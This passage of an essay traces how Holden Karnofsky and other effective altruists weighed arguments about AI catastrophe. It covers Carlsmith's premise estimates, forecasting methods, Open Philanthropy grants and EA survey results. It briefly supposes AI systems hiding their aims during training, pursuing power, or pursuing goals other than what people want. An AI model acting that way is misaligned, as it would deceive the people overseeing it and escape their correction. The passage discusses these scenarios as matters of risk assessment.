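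The reviews of Carlsmith's report support this, at least for the totals. Informed readers of the report differ by a factor of three million, so a minister can't announce that the risk is 5%, or that it is negligible, and expect everyone to accept it. The individual steps are easier to defend in public. A rule that companies must test their systems for hidden power-seeking can be justified by the claim that such behaviour is plausible and that missing it would be harmful. Even the superforecasters, who gave a low total, put the third premise at 58%.

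Breaking the argument into steps makes its reasoning more trustworthy but its final probability somewhat less trustworthy. Carlsmith's six premises let anyone see that he and the superforecasters disagree about whether people could contain a dangerous system, and look for evidence on that. Without the premises, the two sides would have known only that he was more worried. But the final probability also depends on things that aren't facts about AI, namely how many steps the writer chose, whether those steps must all hold for catastrophe or for safety, and whether readers could really imagine the early steps coming true.

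A person can avoid some of this damage by writing down a direct guess at the total before looking at the steps, as Good Judgment asked the superforecasters to consider. They can then fill in one chain of steps for catastrophe and another for survival, and check whether the two results add up to 100%, which they usually won't. Someone who gets 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival has left 72.5% of the probability unaccounted for, and will learn more from working out what happens in those cases than from adjusting the original numbers.

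## Why did Karnofsky come to fund work on AI risk?

Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. He heard it from admirers of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, the charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He found the subject fascinating and could see the basic logic, but he didn't fund work on it for years. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled feeling unqualified to judge the Institute's ideas. He cared most that hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed them. He took this to mean that experts had strong counterarguments he hadn't heard, much as Alexander trusts that archaeologists have good answers to Velikovsky.

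In a post that GiveWell (2010) published, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he didn't think the Institute was a good place for a donor's money.

### The critique of 2012

People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Institute. In May 2012 Karnofsky wrote a long post on Less Wrong, the rationalists' main forum, explaining why he wouldn't recommend it. He had three objections to its argument.

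Karnofsky first supposed that the Institute had built an AI vastly more intelligent than people, given it goals the Institute believed were "Friendly", and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the reasoning. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because the goals or the AI's understanding of the world might be subtly wrong, and nobody would have tested the theory before everything depended on it.

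He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action itself. He argued that nearly all software worked as a tool, so advanced AI probably could too. He thought that if the Institute had any effect, it was more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, because it encouraged people to build friendly agents.

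His last objection was that the Institute's scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance." It seemed to require AI to surpass people at everything suddenly, before less capable systems had changed the world so much that earlier safety theories no longer applied. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

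The complaint about hidden conditions and the warning against one enormous bet on an untested theory both concern the form of the argument. The claim about tools is a prediction about how people will build AI, and events could refute it. Karnofsky also used a short chain of reasoning himself. If there is less than a 10% chance that the theory is relevant, and less than a 10% chance that it works when someone relies on it, the chance of both is under 1%.

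The rest of his case was the kind of evidence a cluster thinker collects. The Institute had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and its supporters seemed to think they were unusually rational but had achieved little that would show it. In 2009 the Institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Some supporters replied that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging and pointed out that the Institute's most prominent figures rejected it too.

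Karnofsky also mentioned several more familiar doubts, such as that advanced AI might be far away, might be less powerful than the Institute feared, or might prefer bargaining with humans to attacking them. He wrote that if those had been the only objections, he would have found the scenario likely enough to justify investment.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, largely agreed about its past incompetence and said that it hadn't answered the other points clearly in writing. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky replied that calling an AI a "tool" makes it sound safer but doesn't make the mathematics needed for its safety much easier. A system administrator replied more simply that he routinely writes programs that answer a question and, once one does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. His argument needs no theory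 of superintelligence, only the assumption that people prefer to automate their work, and it predicted what AI companies would later want to build better than the comparison with Google Maps did.

### The experts who weren't there

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues weren't interested in the Institute's concerns or didn't want to look unserious by discussing them, but these colleagues didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In June 2014, he admitted in GiveWell's post on sequence and cluster thinking that he had underestimated how much research lay behind views like the Institute's. By then, he suspected that the field was neglecting the problem without good reason.

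Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very similar to the Institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values with ours was a problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and none of the AI researchers he saw used his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 finally convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

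Invented numbers show how much this sort of silence can matter. Suppose he began 80% confident that experts had strong counterarguments, and thought that if they did, a prominent book would bring them out 80% of the time. When none appear, his confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 44%

If a conference is an equally good and independent test, and again no strong counterargument emerges, it falls to about 14%.

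Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because he came to interpret expert opinion differently, though the experts' views had changed little. He had treated their lack of interest as evidence against the argument, then discovered that it mostly didn't reflect considered objections. He came to believe that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the Institute's staff. This removed a reason to reject the argument without giving him a reason to accept it. He also had to assess the published criticisms himself, so he still relied partly on his own judgment of the arguments.

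Better arguments alone had surprisingly little influence on Karnofsky. He says the book that influenced him most made a case he already knew, and that he was swayed by how people received it.

Progress in AI mattered more directly because it undermined his claim about tools. Deep learning trains large networks on data, and reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. Together they made it look easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. They also made it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers, whereas he had pictured a program that would show the user its reasoning.

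Karnofsky's view of the people worried about AI also changed. He had assumed they relied on tiny probabilities, but found that staff at the Institute, and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, usually argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. Shulman, who seemed to read research as critically as GiveWell did, especially impressed him. Karnofsky shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind, though he could hardly have measured its effect.

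These changes reflected a broader one in how much Karnofsky trusted reasoning. In 2007 he thought that one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable, and that good ideas nearly always came from trying something, seeing what happened and adjusting. His reading of history made him less sure. Jeremy Bentham used fairly simple logic to reach conclusions that shocked people, including support for equal rights for women, the decriminalisation of homosexuality and the abolition of slavery, and most of them look right today. Karnofsky had expected such a thinker to have been badly wrong much more often. This is some evidence for trusting reasoning, but we remember Bentham partly because later generations agreed with him, and few people now read the confident reasoners who were wrong.

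Karnofsky still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it was logical and had no obvious flaw, but he changed his mind about how much time to spend investigating one. In the Open Philanthropy account, which *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises, he also defended people with little time to investigate who give to proven charities.

### The bet of 2016

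Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016. The decision depended heavily on how soon AI might transform the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years, and called that view moderately robust. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

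Giving two figures applies his idea of robustness directly. A person who refuses to act on moderately robust claims can still use the 1%.

A survey of leading AI researchers fitted the estimate. Asked when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs, they gave a median answer of 2024 and a mean of 2034. But Karnofsky gave the survey little weight because he suspected they had answered off the top of their heads. He relied more on long discussions with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also done the calculations for the earlier startup example. With three others, they listed the kinds of reasoning that AI still couldn't do and asked what it would take to solve each. The list didn't look especially long, and nothing on it clearly needed decades of trial and error.

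Recent results made this easier to believe. In a yearly image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% error rate of a trained human. The same general method was also improving speech recognition and Go-playing programs.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the three were close friends, relatively early in their careers and not a representative sample, but he thought it would be foolish to ignore what he had learned from them for those reasons. That seems right, but most of the conversations were private, so outsiders had little to check, and he said his post couldn't be very convincing to them.

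He also had to explain why this wasn't the Pascal's mugging he had complained about in 2012. He answered that he hadn't picked 10% out of reluctance to name a smaller number. The investigation could have lowered it, for instance if the list of unsolved problems had been much longer or his advisers more pessimistic. He also gave low probabilities to other advances, such as a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. A good test of any speculative estimate is to ask what would have made it lower, and whether the same person ever gives low estimates to things that sound similar.

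In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that the cause was extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. He thought there was only a 10% chance that the work would matter within 20 years, but that the stakes more than made up for this. This is an expected-value argument, but his cap on the weight given to uncertain perspectives didn't block it because he no longer thought the probability was extremely uncertain.

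He now doubted other steps in the argument. He guessed that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, because people would take precautions. His biggest reservation had long been whether anyone could usefully prepare for a technology that might be a century away. He also worried that drawing attention to the risk could provoke bad regulation, and that his closest advisers and other effective altruists formed an "echo chamber".

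To test this, Open Philanthropy's staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they didn't already know well, making a particular effort to find critics, and spoke with 25. Strong sceptics were rarer than expected, and most of the researchers seemed generally supportive. But most hadn't spent much time on the question, and a few prominent people whom the staff thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky had given the survey less weight because its respondents hadn't thought hard, and these conversations should be given less weight for the same reason. He said the conversations had made him only slightly more positive.

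### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Five years later Karnofsky made the case to the public in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that this could be the most important century in history, because AI might automate nearly all the work of advancing science and technology. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he put the chance of such AI by 2100 at about two thirds. If it came, he thought it at least 50% likely that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he thought it at least 50% likely that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplied together, these give

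2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6

or about 17%. Stopping after the second step gives 33%. He summed up his view as a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another".

Most people first think this is too wild to be true. Karnofsky said he did too, and tried to quantify that reaction. If humanity lasts about as long as it already has, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all. Only one of them can be the most important, so before any evidence, the chance that it is ours is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. If civilisation might last for billions of years, the chance is below one in ten million.

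He replied that our century is plainly not a random one. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, we are living very near the beginning, when a galactic civilisation would have to get started. If it starts in the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that it starts in any given one is about one in 1,000. The world economy has also grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at this rate for even 100 more centuries.

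Getting from one in 1,000 to one in six takes evidence about 200 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. From a starting point of one in ten million, the evidence would have to be about two million times as likely. Nearly all of the disagreement can therefore come from the choice of starting point rather than from evidence about AI. Karnofsky's choice is reasonable, because we know that we live early and in a period of rapid change. But it assumes that a galactic civilisation is coming, which is one of the stranger parts of the argument.

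Another way to set the bar is to ask how long people have been trying. Open Philanthropy commissioned a report on what someone should predict if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that it hadn't succeeded yet. A simple rule, invented for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow, says that after *n* years of failure the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI research began, to 2021 gives 65 years of failure. The chance of success by 2036 is then

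15 ÷ (65 + 15 + 1) ≈ 19%

If people had been trying for 3,000 years, the estimate would be about 0.5%. The report used more elaborate versions of this method and gave an estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. So failing for a few decades is weak evidence that success is far away.

Karnofsky also didn't treat a few bad AI forecasts from half a century ago as proof that every later one was wrong. The worst hype seems to have come between 1956 and 1973, and researchers rarely predicted human-level AI in the near future after that.

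*The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"* argues that the series lacks the rigour it promises and that its claims are vague or shift. The phrase "in one sense or another" supports the second criticism. AI could transform the world this century and several equally large changes could follow, in which case a later century might matter more. This makes the series' title doubtful, but a funder worried about AI killing or disempowering people doesn't need it to be true.

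### Four angles on one question

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky compared the forecasts. The most detailed was Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, in which she estimated when it will be affordable to train an AI as large as a human brain. Her estimate depends on how much computing a brain does, how much more it takes to train a system of that size on hard tasks, how quickly computing gets cheaper, and how much someone would be willing to pay.

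Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training a system the size of a brain would cost $1 trillion today, that the price halves every two and a half years, and that a company would pay $1 billion. The price has to fall by a factor of 1,000, which takes ten halvings, or 25 years. If the training needs 100 times as much computing as assumed, that adds only about 17 years. A large error in the estimate matters this little only if the method is basically right. If a system that size isn't enough because researchers still lack some essential idea, cheaper computing won't supply that idea.

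| Forecast of transformative AI | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
| Years and effort so far | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | Over 10% | About 50% | About 67% |

Economic growth has sped up over thousands of years, and if that pattern continued, growth would pass 30% a year sometime between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky didn't put much weight on this projection, since growth has been fairly steady for the last two centuries.

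These forecasts date from 2021. Cotra, one of the forecasters, had a median of about 2050 when she wrote her report, but in August 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Karnofsky was using cluster thinking here in at least one respect, because he compared several ways of answering a question and checked that they didn't contradict one another too badly. The methods differ, and any of them could have produced a result that counted against his view. The survey, for example, might have pointed to the year 2300. But Open Philanthropy had produced most of the reports, as he disclosed, and its staff had chosen which questions to ask. The biological anchors report based its estimate of how much computing a brain does on another Open Philanthropy report. Outside economists, neuroscientists and AI researchers reviewed several of the reports, which protects against simple mistakes but less well against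 everyone involved asking the same sort of question.

Karnofsky's final estimates follow the survey and the biological anchors much more closely than the forecast based on years and effort. For 2060, the three average about 38%, but he estimated 50%. He gave less weight to the forecast based on years and effort, the lowest of the three, because by design it leaves out everything known about how AI works. He used it to decide how much evidence he needed, and used the other two as that evidence.

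A bigger limitation is that all four perspectives support the same early step in the argument. They concern when transformative AI will arrive, and provide very little evidence about whether it will have dangerous goals, whether people could stop it, or whether a grant would help. Their combined support strengthens that step, but the argument is still as weak as its other steps. Cold Takes' *Most Important Century* leaves the detailed case for dangerous goals to a guest post on why modern methods might produce them. A reader could accept every row of the table and, like the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, still think catastrophe unlikely.

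Karnofsky expected readers to object that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He agreed, but disagreed that they should wait for a mature field of experts. He argued that the world might not have time, and that publishing the claims was the best way to attract someone who could refute them. He also thought that anybody who insists on a consensus will never be among the first to notice something important. He was willing to accept "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" for the chance to notice it early.

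Karnofsky probably wouldn't have written that in 2012. The drunk in his example could say the same about jumping from a height, and could add that he had looked for flaws in the idea and found none. Karnofsky, however, had spent years having other people look for flaws, which makes his case different if he found the right people.

### The grants and the friends

Open Philanthropy took its first large step into the field in 2015, when it added about $1.2 million to a research programme that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, was running mainly on a $10 million gift from Elon Musk. In 2017 it granted OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start a centre at Georgetown University that studies AI and national security.

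The main purpose of the OpenAI grant was influence, and it came with a board seat for Karnofsky. The $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion in commitments that OpenAI's founders had already announced. Open Philanthropy disclosed that its technical advisers Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2021 the Amodeis and Olah helped found Anthropic, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board. Coefficient Giving dates his departure from Open Philanthropy to April 2024, and according to Longterm Wiki he joined Anthropic in 2025.

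Critics object that a foundation worried about a race to build dangerous AI helped to legitimise one of the companies in it. They also object that Karnofsky judged the case for the grant when he was about to marry into the family of one of its beneficiaries. Disclosing this lets other people discount his judgment but doesn't make it independent. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky compared relying on AI researchers for forecasts to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, because they have only part of the picture. The comparison applies more strongly to Karnofsky, whose wife co-founded the AI company where he now works.

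These ties can't fully explain why he came to fund the work. He had been arguing with the Institute's supporters since 2007, and the reception of Bostrom's book had changed his mind before OpenAI existed. His 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years also barely depends on his friends. Without their private discussions, the survey would still have supported it, and the later forecast based only on the years and effort spent on AI research came to 8%.

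The decision to fund OpenAI was different because Karnofsky had no survey or historical trend to check his opinion of his friends against. Whether a board seat would make the company safer depended on how particular people would behave under pressure.

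## Did distrust of long arguments change what effective altruists did about AI?

Karnofsky's caution kept him from funding work on AI for years, and he wrote down his reasons. It is harder to tell how the same caution affected the thousands of other effective altruists who chose careers, gave money or ran student groups. Some of them publicly doubted the argument about AI because of its form. But people can distrust long arguments without having read Karnofsky or Alexander, so similar doubts may have come from elsewhere.

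### Doubters who stayed

In 2018 Ben Garfinkel, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave a sceptical talk called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* at EA Global, the movement's main conference. AI was still a small part of effective altruism. Garfinkel (2018) noted that it received about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants, and that probably fewer than 100 people worldwide worked on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. But more people were changing careers for AI than for most other causes, so he thought it was time to check the reasons for working on it.

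Garfinkel found the published case for a catastrophic accident thin. It consisted mostly of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, much of it written before the rise of deep learning. It relied on fuzzy concepts such as "optimization power", "general intelligence" and "goals", and on toy examples. In the best-known example, a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclip production, and it turns all the world's resources into paperclips. He wasn't sure how much evidence a story like this provides.

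If a concept in an argument is vague, the argument can fail in a way that multiplying the probabilities of its steps won't reveal. A chess program has a goal in the sense that its moves are easiest to predict if you assume it wants to win, but not in the sense that it cares whether anybody switches it off. Someone could use the first sense to argue that AI systems will have goals and the second to argue that those goals are dangerous. Each step would look likely, but the conclusion wouldn't follow from them.

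Garfinkel also thought the toy examples didn't match how researchers build AI. In the paperclip story, a machine is already brilliant when somebody gives it a goal, whereas developers usually specify a goal or feedback first, and the system gets more capable as it trains. The story also assumes that human wishes are too subtle for a machine to grasp, but machines had already learned things that nobody can specify precisely, such as how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter. This is a good objection to the paperclip story but a weaker one to the argument that 80,000 Hours now makes, because a system can understand exactly what people want and still pursue something else.

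Garfinkel's most original doubt was whether anyone could do much to make AI go better. Effective altruists often compared AI to the industrial revolution, which changed the world without giving people at the time much power over the result. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to go well could hardly have done anything that would predictably benefit people today. When a listener objected that a problem-solving machine is different from a steam engine, Garfinkel agreed that people might eventually hand so much over to machines that they couldn't take it back. But he doubted that work done now would have much influence on that if it took a thousand years to happen.

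He compared this with nuclear war, where he could set a rough minimum on the danger. Countries have nearly fought one, and he thought it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover. If, for illustration, the chance of such a war this century is 10%, the chance of permanent ruin is at least 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. He couldn't find an equally secure minimum for AI. Karnofsky would call the nuclear estimate more robust, even though the best guess for AI might be far higher.

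Despite his doubts, Garfinkel still thought AI was possibly the most promising cause. He thought that no other cause had a decisive argument either, and that AI had plausible ways to help and very few people trying them. His doubts made him less confident, but he didn't need much confidence to choose AI over the alternatives. By May 2023, he was acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which advises governments and AI companies (Hear This Idea, *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, 2023).

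*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* mostly agrees with Garfinkel and says the field has no good critics. Researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments so obviously wrong that they didn't spend time refuting them. Karnofsky had first taken this silence as a sign of hidden counterarguments. Garfinkel tried to supply some of the missing criticism himself in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, where he went back over the arguments at length with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020). They discussed, for example, that if AI improves smoothly, people should see smaller failures in weaker systems before a catastrophic one. He then took questions from the public in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*.

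Richard Ngo had a similar experience at DeepMind. In *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* (2021), he recalled that when he chose AI safety, he took for granted several arguments he later decided were false. He had also assumed the field would make more sense once he joined it, but after two years on DeepMind's safety team, he still saw unresolved questions and some mistakes in the field's foundations. He left to start a doctorate on those foundations, partly because the job didn't suit him, and wrote a long report on AI risk.

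Ngo and Garfinkel both found weaknesses in the argument and then spent more time on AI, so doubt doesn't always drive people away. These two cases can't show how often it does, because people who found the same weaknesses and went to work on malaria had less reason to write about it.

Garfinkel warned of a subtler problem he called "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, its members may be looking for reasons to believe what they already believe. He said this had happened to him, as he had first worried about accidents and later worried more about AI making wars more likely. Some technical researchers had also dropped the idea of one sudden leap in capability but kept their conclusion.

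This may be honest cluster thinking, in which people keep a conclusion because it never depended on one argument, or it may be the rationalisation that Toner and Beckstead worried about in 2014. One way to tell is to check whether people become less confident when they give up an argument. Someone who drops a major reason for a belief but stays just as confident should be able to say what new evidence replaced it.

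### Thought experiments as one guide among several

Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on Karnofsky's startup example in 2014, wrote a series of posts in 2022 about how to predict what future AI systems will be like. In his introduction, *More Is Different for AI*, he distinguished an "Engineering" approach from a "Philosophy" approach, which lead to very different predictions about the main dangers. He said that people committed to Engineering tend to think Philosophy is confused and ungrounded, while people committed to Philosophy tend to think most engineering work is irrelevant to long-term safety. He had started out mostly favoring Engineering but had become more sympathetic to Philosophy.

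Steinhardt wanted people to use several guides, which he called anchors, and weigh them by how well they fit the question. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, he gave current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems (those with many interacting parts) 3, and thought experiments 2. Evolution, the economy, humans and several others each got 0.5 or less. Thought experiments made up a little under a fifth of the total weight.

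Suppose a thought experiment suggests a 60% chance that advanced systems will hide their aims in training, experience with current systems suggests 5%, and the study of complex systems suggests 20%. With Steinhardt's three main weights, the average is

(4 × 5% + 3 × 20% + 2 × 60%) ÷ 9 ≈ 22%

Someone who used only the thought experiment and current systems would get about 51% by favouring the thought experiment five to one, and about 14% by favouring current systems five to one. Steinhardt thought neither ratio was defensible, though many people implicitly used ratios at least that extreme. He considered two to one reasonable in either direction.

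This is cluster thinking, but it works differently from Karnofsky's weighing of charities. A probability can't exceed 100%, so no guide can outweigh all the others with a huge number. Averaging also gives thought experiments some influence on people who had ignored them. In this example, a researcher who looked only at current systems would say 5%, and Steinhardt's average would raise that to 22%. He thought the typical machine learning researcher had almost no sympathy for Philosophy, so for that audience his method strengthened the case for worrying about AI.

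A reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes in AI came from engineering, and asked for any sign that philosophers predict better. Steinhardt replied under *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that he thought the two approaches had different strengths. He said the field's default was about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and that he would go closer to half and half. Another reader thought abstract weights could make people worse at answering specific questions, since future systems will resemble humans in some ways and not in others. That complaint is fair, and Steinhardt himself had said that the right weights depend on the question. The weights are useful mainly because they help people see that they disagree about method before they argue about AI.

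Steinhardt is the most likely person outside Open Philanthropy to have been influenced by Karnofsky's ideas, since the two had worked on them together. But Steinhardt based his method on the habits of successful forecasters, who usually average over many worldviews. Karnofsky had drawn on the same research on forecasters, so that could be why their approaches are similar.

### Paying for objections

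A funder can try to attract good critics to a field that lacks them by offering prize money. In September 2022, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund published its own probabilities and offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved one of them far enough. "AGI" in the table stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do.

| Claim | Future Fund's probability | Fall that would win | Rise that would win |
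|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, losing control of it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | To 7% | To 35% |
| People develop AGI by January 2043 | 20% | To 10% | To 45% |
| People develop AGI by January 2100 | 60% | To 30% | No prize |

Few organisations have exposed their views to criticism so clearly. Under the rule for updating odds that Alexander used, an essay would justify a fall from 15% to 7% if it were about 2.3 times as likely to appear and convince the judges when the risk is small as when it is large. To justify a rise to 35%, it would have to be about three times as likely to do so when the risk is large as when it is small. Those ratios would be harder to reach than they sound, because the judges knew the subject and had presumably heard most of the arguments. Someone drafting an entry wrote in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?* that the top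 prize of $1.5 million had always seemed unlikely to be won because it required such a large shift.

Someone working in the field objected that even a big change in these numbers might not change what funders should do, because at 7% the danger would still be enormous and somebody would still have to find solutions. A lower risk might move some money to other dangers, but the contest didn't cover which solutions would work. It was a much harder test of the claim that AI is dangerous than of the claim that a grant can help, although Karnofsky and Garfinkel both already had serious doubts about the second claim.

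FTX collapsed in November, before the contest finished. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran what it called a spiritual successor, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. It wanted new considerations that could influence its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Rewarding useful considerations is more realistic than requiring one essay to change a funder's mind, but it makes it harder to tell whether anyone's mind changed.

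An essay by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, which won one of the $50,000 first prizes, argues that financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years. People who expect to die soon, or to become much richer, have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise if investors expect either. Those rates can reflect the views of investors who have never heard of AI alignment.

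Outside its essay contest, Open Philanthropy gave a larger prize of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters and experts tried to persuade one another about existential risks. It called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research, 28 times the prize money in the contest.

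Both winners offered an outside view, the kind of evidence cluster thinkers value. Neither funder is known to have changed a published probability because of them. The Future Fund had no time to, and awarding a prize for the best challenge doesn't mean conceding that the challenge succeeded. Still, Open Philanthropy spent a lot of money on people who might show it was wrong, which it would have had little reason to do if it were certain of its own chain of reasoning.

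### Does half a victory count?

People who have already decided to work on AI also use Karnofsky's distinction to argue about tactics. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, wrote that his biggest disagreement with people he met at an EA Global conference was about cluster and sequence thinking. They often asked whether a policy or technical success mattered without some other, harder success. He answered that the harder one might well never come, but that the easier one still seemed useful and could turn out to matter in another way.

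Suppose the easier success is a law that makes AI companies report dangerous incidents, and the harder one is an international agreement to halt the riskiest training, with a 5% chance of happening. If the law lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, but only when the agreement exists, it is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points. Now suppose that without the agreement there is a one-in-five chance that the law helps anyway, perhaps by alerting a government in time, and lowers the risk by one point. That adds

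0.95 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.19

and makes the law worth nearly three times as much. The numbers are invented, but they show how easily someone can undervalue a modest law by assuming that it needs a treaty.

A reader replied that a sequence thinker could do this too, because Levin had described a way the law could help and anyone can add that to a model. The answer was that people who rely on simple models can add such mechanisms but tend to leave them out, and then wrongly conclude that some part is necessary. The reader suspected that the meaning of the terms was drifting, because forgetting a mechanism is not the mistake Karnofsky had in mind. The reader also asked for evidence that sequence thinkers forget mechanisms more often, and suspected there was little besides a general impression.

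The reader was right about the definition. Levin's opponents were treating a disjunctive problem as a conjunctive one, a mistake that Yudkowsky, a critic of cluster thinking, had also warned against. But Levin may still be right that people who picture only one path to success overlook others, and his advice works whatever one calls it. The exchange is also clear evidence of Karnofsky's influence, because participants used his terms and one quoted his post at length, saying it described their own gradual move away from sequence thinking. In this case cluster thinking made people more willing to act, because it gave them a reason to pursue a law that might not be enough.

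### What the surveys show

The best evidence about the wider community comes from the EA Survey, in which effective altruists have ranked causes since 2015. In the first survey, global health and poverty was clearly ahead. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty, and 54%, or about 23% of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

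In the newest results, AI has caught up with global poverty as a priority. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* reports ratings from about 1,850 people. For each cause, about 70% thought it should be a top or near-top priority.

| Cause | Share calling it a top priority |
|---|---|
| Risks from AI | 35% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% |
| Animal welfare | 21% |
| Biosecurity | 15% |
| Mental health | 5% |

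Even after two years of headlines about ChatGPT and its successors, 65% of respondents did not call AI a top priority. Asked how to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. That resembles Karnofsky's worldview diversification much more than a decision to put everything into the cause with the largest stakes. But it may also be the average of many people who disagree. A few respondents did give everything to one category, and a group split among such people would produce a balanced average even though none of them favored a balance.

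Respondents who were more involved in the movement gave more to longtermist causes (38.9% vs. 29.7% among the less involved) and less to helping people in the near term (29.6% vs. 45.8%). Moss and Schmiess found the same pattern in an earlier survey. Longer exposure to the arguments may persuade people, or those who aren't persuaded may leave. Garfinkel had suggested another explanation, that AI is fun to talk about and that interest in it had become part of the community's culture.

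Pedersen and Moss also asked about attitudes close to the cautions themselves. On average, respondents mildly disagreed that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. They somewhat agreed that they were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects, and were neutral about ignoring risk in pursuit of higher expected value. So Alexander's policy of trusting the professors never became the majority view. That isn't surprising in a movement that attracts people who like arguments. In an earlier *EA Survey*, respondents strongly tended to say that the movement's abstract ideas had mattered more to them than its particular causes.

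People who wanted less deference to experts, or who were more comfortable with risk, also tended to rate AI higher, as one would expect if the cautions hold some people back. Causation could also run the other way, because someone who becomes convinced about AI soon finds that many experts disagree, and may then decide to trust experts less.

Between 2022 and 2024, support for AI rose, but average agreement with these statements hardly changed. Longtermism and deference to experts each fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. If people had turned to AI because they had become more willing to follow strange arguments, their answers about deference and risk should have shifted more. They more likely kept their standards and saw more evidence, though different people may have answered in the two years.

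### When the answer is AI

In 2025, 80,000 Hours made helping people work on advanced AI its strategic focus. It had been known for comparing many problems and helping readers choose among them, and some effective altruists complained that it was treating the comparison as finished. They also saw local and university groups turning into AI safety groups, and newcomers who knew a lot about AI policy but had never thought about which charities are effective.

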